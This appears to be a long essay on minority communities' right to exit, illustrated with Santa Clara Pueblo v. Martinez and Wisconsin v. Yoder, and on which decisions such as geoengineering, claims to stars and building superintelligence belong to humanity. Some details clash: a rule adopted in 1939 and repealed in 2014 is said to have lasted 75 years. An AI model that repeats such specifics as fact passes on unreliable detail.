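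His best argument is that an authority with the power to correct communities can do more harm than any of them. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, and officials often claimed that this was for the children's good. A mistaken government can break up families across a continent, which harms far more people than one cruel village could. Families could not hide from such a policy if a superintelligence enforced it.

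Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* and a later essay on exit that the people who most need the freedom to leave are the least able to use it. In many strict communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and learn early that a good woman obeys. She added that a woman should not have to give up her family and faith to escape unfair treatment. Her criticism also applies to Kymlicka, because a community with fair written rules could pass his test even though much of the control over women happens at home.

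The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar tries to spare women that choice in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). She would divide authority over a single subject between the community and the state. For example, a religious court might decide whether a couple are married while a civil court divides their property. If one authority fails them, members can turn to the other at agreed points. This gives the community a reason to treat its members well, because otherwise it loses part of its authority over them.

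In the valley, the elders might control religious teaching while a wider authority sets a minimum standard in mathematics. A pupil of 14 could ask that authority for lessons without leaving home. But she would still live with parents who might object, so the scheme depends on vulnerable people being willing to use it.

### A mother who wanted to stay

In 1941 Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a New Mexico tribe more than 600 years old, married a Navajo man. Two years earlier, the Pueblo had adopted a rule that gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but denied it to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and stayed there as adults, but they could not vote in tribal elections and would have no right to inherit her home or remain on the reservation after she died.

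Martinez tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule, and then she and her daughter Audrey sued. A 1968 federal law required tribes to give everyone in their jurisdiction equal protection of their laws. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the suit without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the law let federal courts review a tribe's decision to detain someone, but not a complaint like hers. Congress had wanted to protect tribal self-government as well as individuals, and the justices thought tribal forums might understand tribal customs better. The ruling left Martinez with a federal right to equal protection that she could enforce only through the Pueblo itself.

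The trial judge had defended the rule by arguing that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditions would keep their culture alive, since they "must live with the decision every day." Martinez also had to live with the rule, but she had no power to change it.

According to the appeals court's opinion, available on Justia, the Pueblo adopted the rule in response to a marked increase in marriages with outsiders. The rule therefore both protected the Pueblo from outsiders and restricted its women. Outsiders could ask whether the Pueblo might have protected itself equally well without burdening one group of members, for instance by admitting only children who grew up on the reservation, whichever parent was a member. The appeals court similarly found that the rule did not rationally identify who was culturally Santa Claran.

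Members voted overwhelmingly in 2012 to change the policy, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 25 26* (2025) records the repeal of the old rule in December 2014. The application rules in the Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026) refer to "the parent who is a member," who could be a mother or a father.

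Kukathas could fairly say that the community corrected itself without outside force. But the rule had lasted 75 years, so some of the people it excluded had spent most of their lives under it. The freedom to leave didn't help Martinez, because leaving would have meant losing the home and community she wanted for her children. Shachar's approach might have let the Pueblo keep control over elections and ceremonies while another authority secured the children's right to stay in their mother's house. But the Pueblo might have objected that land was what it most needed to control.

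### Two more years of school

Martinez could at least sue on her own behalf, but children often depend on the adults whose decisions affect them, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three Amish fathers, members of a Christian tradition that keeps apart from modern society, stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and Wisconsin required attendance until 16, so a local court fined each father $5. The state's superintendent of schools had rejected their lawyer's proposed compromise, which was modeled on Pennsylvania's arrangement. Amish teenagers there took Amish-taught classes for three hours a week and worked at home the rest of the time.

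The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. An expert on the Amish had testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy their communities in the United States, and Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the extra schooling would achieve little. No local Amish person was known to have committed a crime or received public assistance, and Wisconsin had no evidence that those who left the Amish became a burden on others. Burger limited the ruling to religious claims and doubted that many other groups could make such a strong case.

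Justice Byron White agreed with the result but called the question close. Some Amish children might want to become physicists or ballet dancers, he wrote, and the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them for a life they might choose later. He added that the case would have been very different if the Amish had refused all schooling.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and largely left out the children's. Only one of the three, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she said she had left school because of her religion. Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear the other two before exempting their fathers. He thought it practical to ask every school-age Amish child in the state, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

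Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents without claiming that any child wanted to attend high school. He also argued that if the state saved children from their parents' religion, it would largely determine their religious future itself. This is a serious objection to Douglas's remedy. Frieda spoke in public at her own father's trial, so he may have influenced her answer. Two years of high school would also have influenced it if a judge had asked her again afterward.

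The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a standard that depends less on what a child says at 15. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he described rights that adults must hold in trust for a child until she can use them. A girl of six cannot choose a career or a husband, but adults can act now in ways that leave her no choice later. If her parents take her to church, she can stop going when she grows up, but if they never teach her to read, they close off most careers before she can consider them.

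The American philosopher Claudia Mills objected that nobody can keep every future open. A child who spends her afternoons on the violin will not become a gymnast, and one who tries everything may never find out what it is like to be good at something. The Amish parents could have made the same point. Their children learned farm work and grew into the community at the age when Wisconsin required them to be in high school, so two more years of school might have made an Amish life harder to choose.

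A more modest standard avoids this objection. Parents may favour one way of life, as long as their child could still live decently in another. A superintelligence would make this standard easier to meet. If it could teach a woman of 20 in a few months what high school teaches in four years, she would lose much less by leaving school at 14. This strengthens the parents' case, but only if she finds out that she can catch up. Some abilities are also hard to gain later in life, and few people become ballet dancers if they start at 20.

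### Many communities under a thin common authority

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that no single community would be best for everybody, so he proposes a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like. A community could ban books or abolish private property, provided that people were free to leave. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick admits that children pose a difficulty, which he does not resolve. Somebody must ensure that they learn what other communities exist, but their own community may think it important that they don't hear about a sexually permissive one a hundred miles away.

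In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the blogger Alexander (2014) developed a similar idea from an online role-playing game. In the version that Slate Star Codex Abridged reprints, a wizard offers a free ship to any group that wants to settle an empty island under its own rules. A common government called UniGov prevents wars and controls pollution between the islands. Each community decides how much outside media it will let in.

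Alexander settles Nozick's difficulty in favour of the child. In his example, a daughter grows up as an atheist and a lesbian on a conservative Christian island. She can go to a UniGov embassy at any time and get a free ticket out, and UniGov will burn down any city that tries to stop her. Because a child may be too young or frightened to ask, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child takes a UniGov class about the other communities and learns where to find the nearest representative.

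Unifixion's blog essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov's mandate to protect the right to leave as very narrow, but protecting children makes it broader than it looks. Officials would have to judge how families behave, write a curriculum, and teach it on islands that otherwise control what information comes in. The class could easily become propaganda for the officials' own way of life.

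Alexander himself doubts that people would use their right to leave often. Americans can already move to another state, or to Canada if they are admitted, but few move for political reasons, because their friends, families and jobs are at home.

### How many people leave, and what it costs them

Estimates of how many people leave the Amish vary widely. In a footnote to his dissent, Douglas cited a study in which 30 percent of the members of one Pennsylvania church had left, along with reports of rates as high as 50 percent elsewhere. In *The Amish* (2013), Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt estimated that about 85 percent of Amish children now join the church as adults. People may stay because they are content or because leaving is too hard, so a high retention rate can't show whether a community treats its members well.

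How much people lose by leaving a community often depends on when they leave. Amish people join the church by adult baptism, and those who leave before it can usually stay in touch with their families. The church may shun someone who leaves afterwards. Property can matter just as much. Hutterites, another Christian group, own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court refused a share of a Hutterite colony's assets to members whom the colony had expelled for joining another church, so they left with almost nothing after years of work there.

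A community can also make the outside world seem unbearable. A passage on Slate Star Codex describes purity rules under which some Romani communities regard all outsiders as polluted. These rules, together with outsiders' contempt for Romani people, leave an expelled member with no company he could tolerate, so the community's court can enforce its judgments just by threatening expulsion.

In general, leaders can impose almost any burden on a member that is easier to bear than leaving. Suppose that, for one woman, leaving her community would be as bad as losing $100,000: $60,000 for housing and training, and $40,000 for the loss of her family's company. She would put up with a rule even if escaping it were worth $90,000 to her. No payment could replace her family, but if someone else covered her housing and training, she would leave unless the leaders relaxed the rule. This support would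 also help members who stayed, because the leaders would have a reason to treat them better.

### A superintelligence that serves the member or the elders

The political theorist William Galston wants liberal states to protect diversity more than personal autonomy, but in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he listed four conditions for a real freedom to leave a community. People must know about other ways of life, be able to assess them, be free from control that amounts to brainwashing, and be fit to take part in at least some other ways of life.

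A superintelligence could make it much easier for a member to leave a community. It could describe life outside accurately, teach her the skills she lacked, and find her a home and a job before she left. It could probably recognise signs of abuse that a visiting official would miss. If she later wanted to return, it could help her do so, although the community would not have to accept her.

But a superintelligence could help the elders just as much. It could read every message and notice that a girl had started asking her cousin about the city. It might predict her departure before she had admitted to herself that she would leave, so the elders could hurry her into a marriage or send her to live with a stricter uncle. Members could no longer grumble in private or break small rules, as they can while enforcement is weak.

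Even Kukathas's theory does not require a superintelligence that deferred to the valley as a community to carry out whatever the elders decided. He asks outsiders to leave communities alone, and an outside power that hunts down a community's dissenters is not doing that. The elders' authority over adults depends on members' continued acquiescence, which means little if nobody can refuse. The superintelligence could help the valley teach its children, keep its records and mend its roofs, but it should not report members' private conversations to the elders or bring back someone who has left.

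Okin's point about what happens at home also raises a worry about intrusion. To find every case of abuse, a superintelligence would have to watch every home, and families might reasonably refuse. Its suspicions would also sometimes be wrong. Suppose 10 of a community's 1,000 children suffer abuse, and a system detects 99 percent of these cases but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other children. It would flag about 20 children, and about half of their families would be innocent. A superintelligence might do far better, but a mistake could do enough harm that a suspicion should first lead to a private conversation with the child. Officials should remove her at once only if she seems to be in immediate danger.

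### A minimum guarantee for every member

A wider authority could let communities make most of their own rules while guaranteeing every member access to information, a private way to complain and the money to leave, though whether the guarantee worked would depend on its details.

Each child would learn that other ways of life exist, what the law forbids adults to do to her and how to get help. This would take hours, so it would disrupt an Amish childhood much less than high school would. The valley's residents could see the material beforehand and add their own account of why people stay. The superintelligence should answer a child's questions without trying to recruit her for the outside world, since it could probably persuade most teenagers of almost anything.

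A private channel is useless if the elders can see who uses it. If only unhappy people asked to talk, asking would reveal that they were unhappy. The superintelligence could avoid this by talking privately with every member twice a year, so that having a conversation revealed nothing. Human visitors could do the same for a community that rejected machines if there were only 256 children, as in Wisconsin in 1968. A mother could also use the channel to write to a daughter the church had shunned. The church could still ask its members to avoid the daughter, but it could not check whether her mother obeyed.

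Paid exit would include housing, training and enough money to live on for perhaps two years. The money should come from common funds outside the community. If ten members of a colony of 100 left with a tenth of its farm, those who stayed would have a smaller farm and a strong reason to stop others from leaving. Outside funding would also avoid the choice the Canadian court faced between the colony's survival and its former members' livelihoods. Alexander's UniGov would charge higher taxes to people who leave a community that paid for their education. The extra tax would discourage them from leaving, and there would be little reason for it if a superintelligence made education almost free.

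The age at which children should gain these rights is harder to settle. Alexander would let the daughter leave the moment she decides to, but a seven-year-old who is angry about his bedtime should not have that right. Protection from abuse should apply from birth. At about 14, a child might have a right to the schooling she wanted even if her parents objected, as Douglas proposed. At 16 or 18, she could have an unconditional right to leave, like any adult. No single age suits every child, and a superintelligence could assess each child's maturity, but a fixed age would be easier for families to understand and harder for anyone to manipulate.

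### Would the guarantee end some ways of life?

According to expert testimony in *Yoder*, two years of high school could destroy the Amish. If so, a reliable offer of money, training and a home elsewhere might destroy them faster. Whether a community shrinks depends on its birth rate as well as on how many people leave. The table assumes that every child grows up, that those who stay marry within the community, and that nobody joins from outside.

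| Children per couple | Share who must stay to keep the community the same size | Size after one generation if half stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Half as large |
| 4 | 50% | The same |
| 6 | 33% | One and a half times as large |

Amish couples have often had six or more children, so their communities could grow even if half the children left. In the case before the U.S. Supreme Court, the expert witness had testified that the Old Order Amish had slowly increased over fifty years despite losing many members. Communities with small families would be in more danger. The valley might not survive a generation in which a third of its young people left.

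The objection is not only about numbers. Devout parents may believe their faith is the only way to salvation, and a class that presents it as one lifestyle among many contradicts them. Arranged marriage may also change when both partners know they could be in another city by evening. Some people value a life they never thought of as optional. The guarantee would make that life very hard to pass on, and its defenders should admit this loss.

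But such a life can continue only if the children remain ignorant or unable to leave, so the parents' claim to it is also a claim on their children. The parents may live by their faith, teach it every day and ask their children to stay. If the children stay only because nobody has told them they can leave, the parents are using them to preserve something they might not want. The Amish already accept part of this reasoning, since they baptize people only once they are old enough to choose it.

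The guarantee of a funded exit would also give outsiders less reason to interfere with communities that honoured it. A church's elders could ban AI tutors, prescribe everyone's clothes and hold four-hour services, and a neighbour who found this oppressive would know that every adult member had the money to leave. The guarantee would change little for a monastery whose members all joined as adults.

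The guarantee would do least for someone like Julia Martinez, who wanted to change her community and stay in it. Easier exit could make reform harder. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people most likely to demand improvements may be the first to leave. A superintelligence could help those who stayed by asking every member privately about a disputed rule and publishing only the totals. The Pueblo's members voted overwhelmingly for change in 2012, but nobody knows how many had already wanted it in 1978 and thought they were alone.

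## Which decisions belong to humanity as a whole?

The right to leave protects people only if they have somewhere else to go. A woman who hates her community's rules can move, but nobody can move away from a change to the planet's climate. No group smaller than humanity includes everyone who would have to live with such a change.

Probably few decisions belong to humanity as a whole. Payments and shared limits can deal with most ordinary spillovers, such as noise from a festival. They work less well when an act's effects can't be confined to the people who chose it, when the act is irreversible, or when one group's choice takes the same choice away from everyone else.

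### Are all three features needed?

Some acts have only one or two of these features, which helps to show how much each one matters.

| Act | Effects reach everyone? | Permanent? | Takes away others' choice? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman erases her memories | No | Yes | No | The woman |
| A mathematician publishes a theorem | Yes | Yes | No | The mathematician |
| A company lights up the night sky with orbiting mirrors | Yes | No | Yes | Humanity, perhaps after a trial |
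| A group claims distant star systems | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Humanity, beforehand |
| A laboratory wipes out a mosquito found on every inhabited continent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Humanity, beforehand |

If wide and permanent effects were enough to make a decision belong to humanity as a whole, humanity would have to license every new idea. A theorem can spread everywhere and can't be taken back, but people can ignore it. A recipe for a deadly virus is different, because one reader who used it could force everyone else to live with the virus.

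The mirrors would take the dark sky away from everybody, but the company could bring them down. People could therefore allow a trial and stop it if they hated the result. If a change is permanent, humanity has to decide beforehand, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

Claiming distant stars would change almost nothing on Earth for a very long time, but it would leave everyone else with fewer stars to choose from. A decision can therefore belong to humanity as a whole even if it hardly affects anyone now alive.

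Whether a decision takes away other people's choices is therefore the most important test, but it is too broad by itself. Someone who builds on a hilltop stops everyone else from building there, but humanity as a whole shouldn't decide who builds on it, because there are plenty of other hilltops. A decision should belong to humanity only if the loss is large and people have no good substitute. Somebody would have to judge this in each case, and people will disagree about who should.

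A superintelligence would change which decisions belong to humanity as a whole. It might restore an extinct beetle from stored DNA, which would make the extinction less serious. But it could also give a small group the power to do what only a rich country can do now.

### One mistake among twenty groups

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. One thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools by almost 1°.

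None of these nations has to be selfish or reckless. They all want what is best for the world, and their estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low. But the nation with the most optimistic estimate is the one that acts. If N groups judge independently, and each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

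If 20 groups can each carry out a harmful act alone, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging it and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With five groups the chance would be 23 percent, and with a hundred it would be over 99 percent.

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

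Vetoes create the reverse problem. If any of 20 groups could veto a beneficial act, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 64 percent. Giving a decision to humanity therefore can't mean giving every nation a veto like the one held by permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

If all 20 groups relied on one superintelligence's forecast, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of mistakenly going ahead would be the chance that the forecast was wrong. But a shared forecast would not help if one nation cared more about its coastline and another about its monsoon, because neither would be making a mistake.

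A superintelligence that would cool the planet at any individual's request would be far more dangerous than one that required a collective decision. If each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly making that request, the chance that at least one would make it is 99.97 percent. So the superintelligence would need to refuse such requests from anyone but humanity as a whole.

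Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity," under which people who could act alone hold back enough to offset this bias, for instance by accepting a vote among everyone able to act. They recognise that this group may be too small, since two of three parties able to act could outvote the third even if millions of other people would suffer. A nation that chose not to develop a technology because it thought it too dangerous would have no vote.

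They also admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, since many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. The leak was permanent and had wide effects, but it wouldn't have required humanity's permission, because it enlarged other people's choices by giving voters information they needed to choose for themselves.

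### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a reason to postpone some permanent acts even when they look worthwhile. Suppose an act has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −12. People could find out which by waiting, at a loss of 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
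|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, then act only if the news is good | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5 |

Acting now is better than never acting, but waiting for the news is better still, because people avoid the loss of 12 if the news is bad. Waiting would be worthwhile as long as the delay itself lost them less than 4.8. If people could undo the act without loss as soon as they got bad news, they could act immediately and expect 6.

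The OECD calls the value of what people learn by delaying a permanent commitment "quasi-option value." It arises only when people are uncertain and have a chance to learn more. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone acted. If people could learn only by acting, waiting would mean giving up the benefits of acting sooner and learning nothing in return. They might do better with a small trial.

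A superintelligence could greatly shorten the wait by running in a week studies that would take human scientists decades. Once it had learned all the relevant facts, the only reason to wait longer would be to give people time to decide what they wanted.

The value of waiting before an irreversible decision doesn't by itself show who should decide, since a village can also wait before cutting down an old forest. But if any one of 20 groups can make the choice for everyone, the other 19 can't keep it open by waiting, so they need a rule that binds all 20.

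### Changes that children inherit

Prospective parents who want a heritable genetic change seem to be asking for something that concerns the whole species. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with such a change until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

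A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing, and that none expressly permitted it. The United States blocks it through a clause in annual spending laws that bars the drug regulator from considering applications. In May 2025, several professional bodies, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium. The same year, an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

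Ordinary heritable editing fits the criteria less well than people often assume, because an edit doesn't spread unless it helps its carriers have more children. Suppose a girl carries two copies of an edited gene, and she and all her descendants have two children each with partners who lack it. Her children each inherit one copy, and every carrier after that passes it on to half of their children on average. In the tenth generation she has 1,024 descendants, but on average only two of them carry the edit.

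A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit a gene, so it would put the edit in almost all 1,024 descendants. Humanity as a whole should decide on changes that spread this way, because other families could not avoid them for long. It should also decide on any change that would separate a large share of people from the common species, for example by leaving them unable to have children with everyone else.

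The strongest reason for caution about an ordinary genetic edit is the risk to the child, who can't consent. Countries already protect children from their parents' medical decisions, and a government could forbid a dangerous edit without consulting other countries. If millions of parents chose the same edit, the species might become more vulnerable to a new disease, so a wider authority could limit how common any one edit became. Parents could then decide within both limits.

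Many people would reject this division. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome calls the genome, in a symbolic sense, the heritage of humanity. Someone who believes this may feel that a family that edits its children's genes is altering something everybody owns. But people have always changed the gene pool by choosing partners, and almost nobody thinks they need humanity's approval to do so.

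### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, most likely with particles spread high in the atmosphere. The planet can have only one average temperature at a time, however well a superintelligence knows what each country wants. People on a low-lying island may want the planet cooler, while farmers elsewhere fear losing their rain.

Current international rules on geoengineering are weak. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to carry out climate-related geoengineering, apart from small scientific studies, until they had adequate science and had considered the risks. The request isn't binding, and the United States never joined the convention. In 2024, governments at the United Nations Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up a group of experts to study the subject.

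Florida banned geoengineering in its own skies in 2025, but a release elsewhere could still dim the sun over the state. Bostrom and his co-authors foresaw this problem with national laws, because the country with the most favourable view of the idea will be the one to allow it. Private companies could also act. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, and Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles.

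Particles put in the stratosphere to reflect sunlight fall out within a year or two, so a brief trial would be reversible, but a long programme might not be. If greenhouse gases kept building up during the programme, stopping suddenly would bring decades of suppressed warming within a few years. Humanity could therefore allow a short trial fairly easily, but should set a much higher bar for a programme that later generations could not safely stop. If a superintelligence could remove the greenhouse gases, stopping would be safe again.

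It could also work out what those who wanted cooling owed the farmers for a failed harvest, much as the festival town paid its neighbours. But payments would not satisfy people who thought nobody should control the climate, and those people could not keep their own part of the sky unaltered. So humanity would have to decide the temperature together, while each town could choose its own sea walls and white roofs.

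### Who may claim the stars?

Enthusiasts who launched self-replicating probes into space would be taking something that nobody owns. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and the later Moon Treaty, which few countries have joined, calls the Moon the "common heritage of mankind" (Prindle Institute, 2024). *Celestial Anarchy* explains that the 1967 treaty forbids governments to extend their territory to other worlds or to support their citizens' property claims there, but argues that private owners could enforce such claims themselves.

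International acceptance of the idea that space belongs to everyone is declining, according to Martinez and Johnson's *Is space a Global Common?* (2026). Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) attributes the decline to lobbying by corporations and rich countries. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they extract in space, and Brookings' *Industrial policy for the final frontier* reports an executive order of August 2025 meant to speed up commercial development. Launching a kilogram once cost roughly $50,000 and now costs less than $1,500, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. As the price falls, more groups could act alone.

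With a superintelligence, the first claims to other star systems could be permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely. Calling the probes back would be nearly impossible, because a radio message sent one year after a probe left at 99 percent of the speed of light would take 99 years to catch it.

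MacAskill calls this likely outcome "seizers keepers" in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He would rather delay settlement, and suggests that new space laws require international agreement before anyone can travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Scientific missions might be exempt. The requirement might meet little resistance now, because most governments think the matter is very remote.

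MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, have proposed a much longer delay, the "long reflection." In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. This applies Arrow and Fisher's argument to the whole future. Waiting could sacrifice little compared with what is at stake, since the galaxy will still be there in a thousand years. The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2021 that somebody would need enormous power to stop everyone from acting in the meantime. That power might be more dangerous than the acts it prevented.

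A reflection that covered only launches beyond the solar system would require much less power. People could go on marrying, inventing and founding towns while they debated those launches.

But there is a reason not to postpone everything. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares agreements to share resources with insurance, which people must buy before lightning strikes the house. While the United States and China both fear losing, each has a reason to promise the other a share. Once one has won, it has little reason to share. So it may be best to agree on the shares early and decide later how to use them.

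It is hard to decide how to divide the shares. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an equal division among eight billion people would give everyone at least a dozen. MacAskill asks whether people not yet born should have shares, how much should remain as nature reserves, and which resources people should govern together. Some owners would have no use for a star and might sell it for very little, so equal shares could soon become very unequal.

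Ternier's *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth* compares two existing models for mining closer to Earth. Under deep-sea mining rules, an international body controls access to the seabed on behalf of everyone. The other model would give mining rights to states. It resembles the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates countries' use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Ternier tends to favour the deep-sea model.

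Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that groups with different values could each get nearly everything they want. For example, most people might make the Milky Way a good place by common-sense standards, while a minority who wanted as much happiness as possible and didn't care where it was took the other galaxies. But under a single majority vote, the majority could ban things that only the minority valued.

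After such a division, what a group did in its own galaxy would mostly be its own business, but humanity would still need a few common rules. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that one group might extort concessions from another by threatening to do something the other hated, such as mistreating animals on a vast scale. The original agreement would have to forbid such threats, because no outsider could easily enforce a ban later.

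### Whether to build a superintelligence at all

A superintelligence would change life for everyone, might be impossible to switch off, and once it existed, nobody could choose to live in a world without one. The decision to build one therefore meets all three criteria. Humanity would have to make that decision with its existing institutions, since there would be no superintelligence yet to help. So far, companies have mostly made it for everyone.

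In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The condition resembles the consensus that the 2015 summit demanded for genome editing. The signatories included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the training of powerful AI systems.

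In Persuasion in 2026, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international ban. He thinks inspectors could enforce one because almost all advanced chips come from one company in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, and because satellites can easily spot large data centres. But better algorithms and smaller chips may soon put the technology within reach of many more groups, so N in the formula is still small but may grow. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord also says a ban and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible.

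A treaty among a few powerful states would not be a decision by all of humanity. Miotti's coalition would use sanctions and export controls against countries that had never agreed to it. This is a defect, but a less serious one than letting one company decide, because a ban can be lifted.

Yet a ban is permanent for anyone who dies while it lasts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of whom a superintelligence might have saved. He compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life whenever

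(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes the risk fall over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He counts only people who are alive now, so the model gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances.

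The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. By the same arithmetic, a treatment would be worth giving if it killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, because 4,200 years is more than 4,000. Hardly anyone would accept that treatment on behalf of the 97 who would die.

The decision to build a superintelligence differs from a patient's decision to have surgery because it affects everyone at once, including people who would refuse. A woman of 90 may reasonably want it built soon, while a man of 20 has time to wait until it is safer. Neither should decide for the other, so the decision has to be a common one. Whoever makes it should count deaths during a delay as a harm, and should end the delay if its harms outweigh what people could learn by waiting.

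### Stalemate, descendants and distance

Even after humanity takes over a decision, it may fail to agree on anything. Failing to agree isn't neutral, because existing arrangements then continue, which suits the people who are content with them. If the world can't agree on geoengineering, for example, a low-lying island goes under water.

MacAskill proposes that major new laws should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. Five years later, the member countries started negotiating permanent ones.

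Expiry dates also carry a risk. If a ban on claiming stars lapsed after 20 years, a group with its probes ready could start claiming them just by blocking the renewal. It would be safer for the expiry date to force a new debate, with permanent acts still forbidden until the debate ended. Reversible acts, such as a small geoengineering trial, could go ahead by default unless a new decision stopped them.

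Most of the people who live with a permanent decision may not be born yet, so they have no vote on it. A superintelligence could try to predict what they would want, but their wants depend partly on what people decide now. MacAskill expects that parents and designers will eventually be able to choose the values of the beings they create. If a generation were made to approve of its ancestors' decision, its approval would not show that the decision was good.

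The present generation can at least leave its successors as many choices as possible. Taken too far, this rule would forbid every generation to settle anywhere in space, since each has successors. A more reasonable rule would let people use some of what they have inherited and keep the rest open, for example by settling a few nearby stars and leaving other galaxies for later.

Humanity might eventually spread too far apart to hold a common debate or vote. A settlement around the nearest star would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question, and one in the Andromeda galaxy would wait about five million. Under the same criteria, most of a distant settlement's decisions would belong to it alone, because their effects would stay there and Earth would lose nothing.

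The exception would be how the settlement treated its own people. A girl born there could not leave for another community if the nearest one was light years away, and no outside official would visit to check whether she wanted to. People on Earth would have to arrange her protection before the ship left, for instance by requiring that each expedition found several independent communities and that a copy of the superintelligence guarantee everyone's right to move between them. The settlers could be free to change any other rule they brought with them.

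## Can nested institutions of the kind Ostrom studied divide authority over a superintelligence?

A superintelligence aboard a settlers' ship would answer to the settlers and to the people who set a few of its rules before launch. One on Earth might take instructions about a single dam from the village that owns it, the farmers downstream, the national government and humanity as a whole. Political scientists have studied overlapping authorities like these since the 1960s, mostly in American suburbs and in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems.

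### Many centres of decision

Reformers in the 1950s complained that a "crazy-quilt pattern" of overlapping governments ran each American metropolis, and wanted to merge them into larger units. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) questioned this ideal of a single dominant centre, nicknamed "Gargantua." They suggested that a metropolis could be polycentric, with many formally independent centres of decision. Vincent Ostrom repeated in *Polycentricity* a decade later that formal independence was the defining feature. The centres work as a system if they take account of each other, for instance by competing for residents, signing contracts or taking disputes to a common court. Polycentric governance therefore means several partly independent centres working under shared rules.

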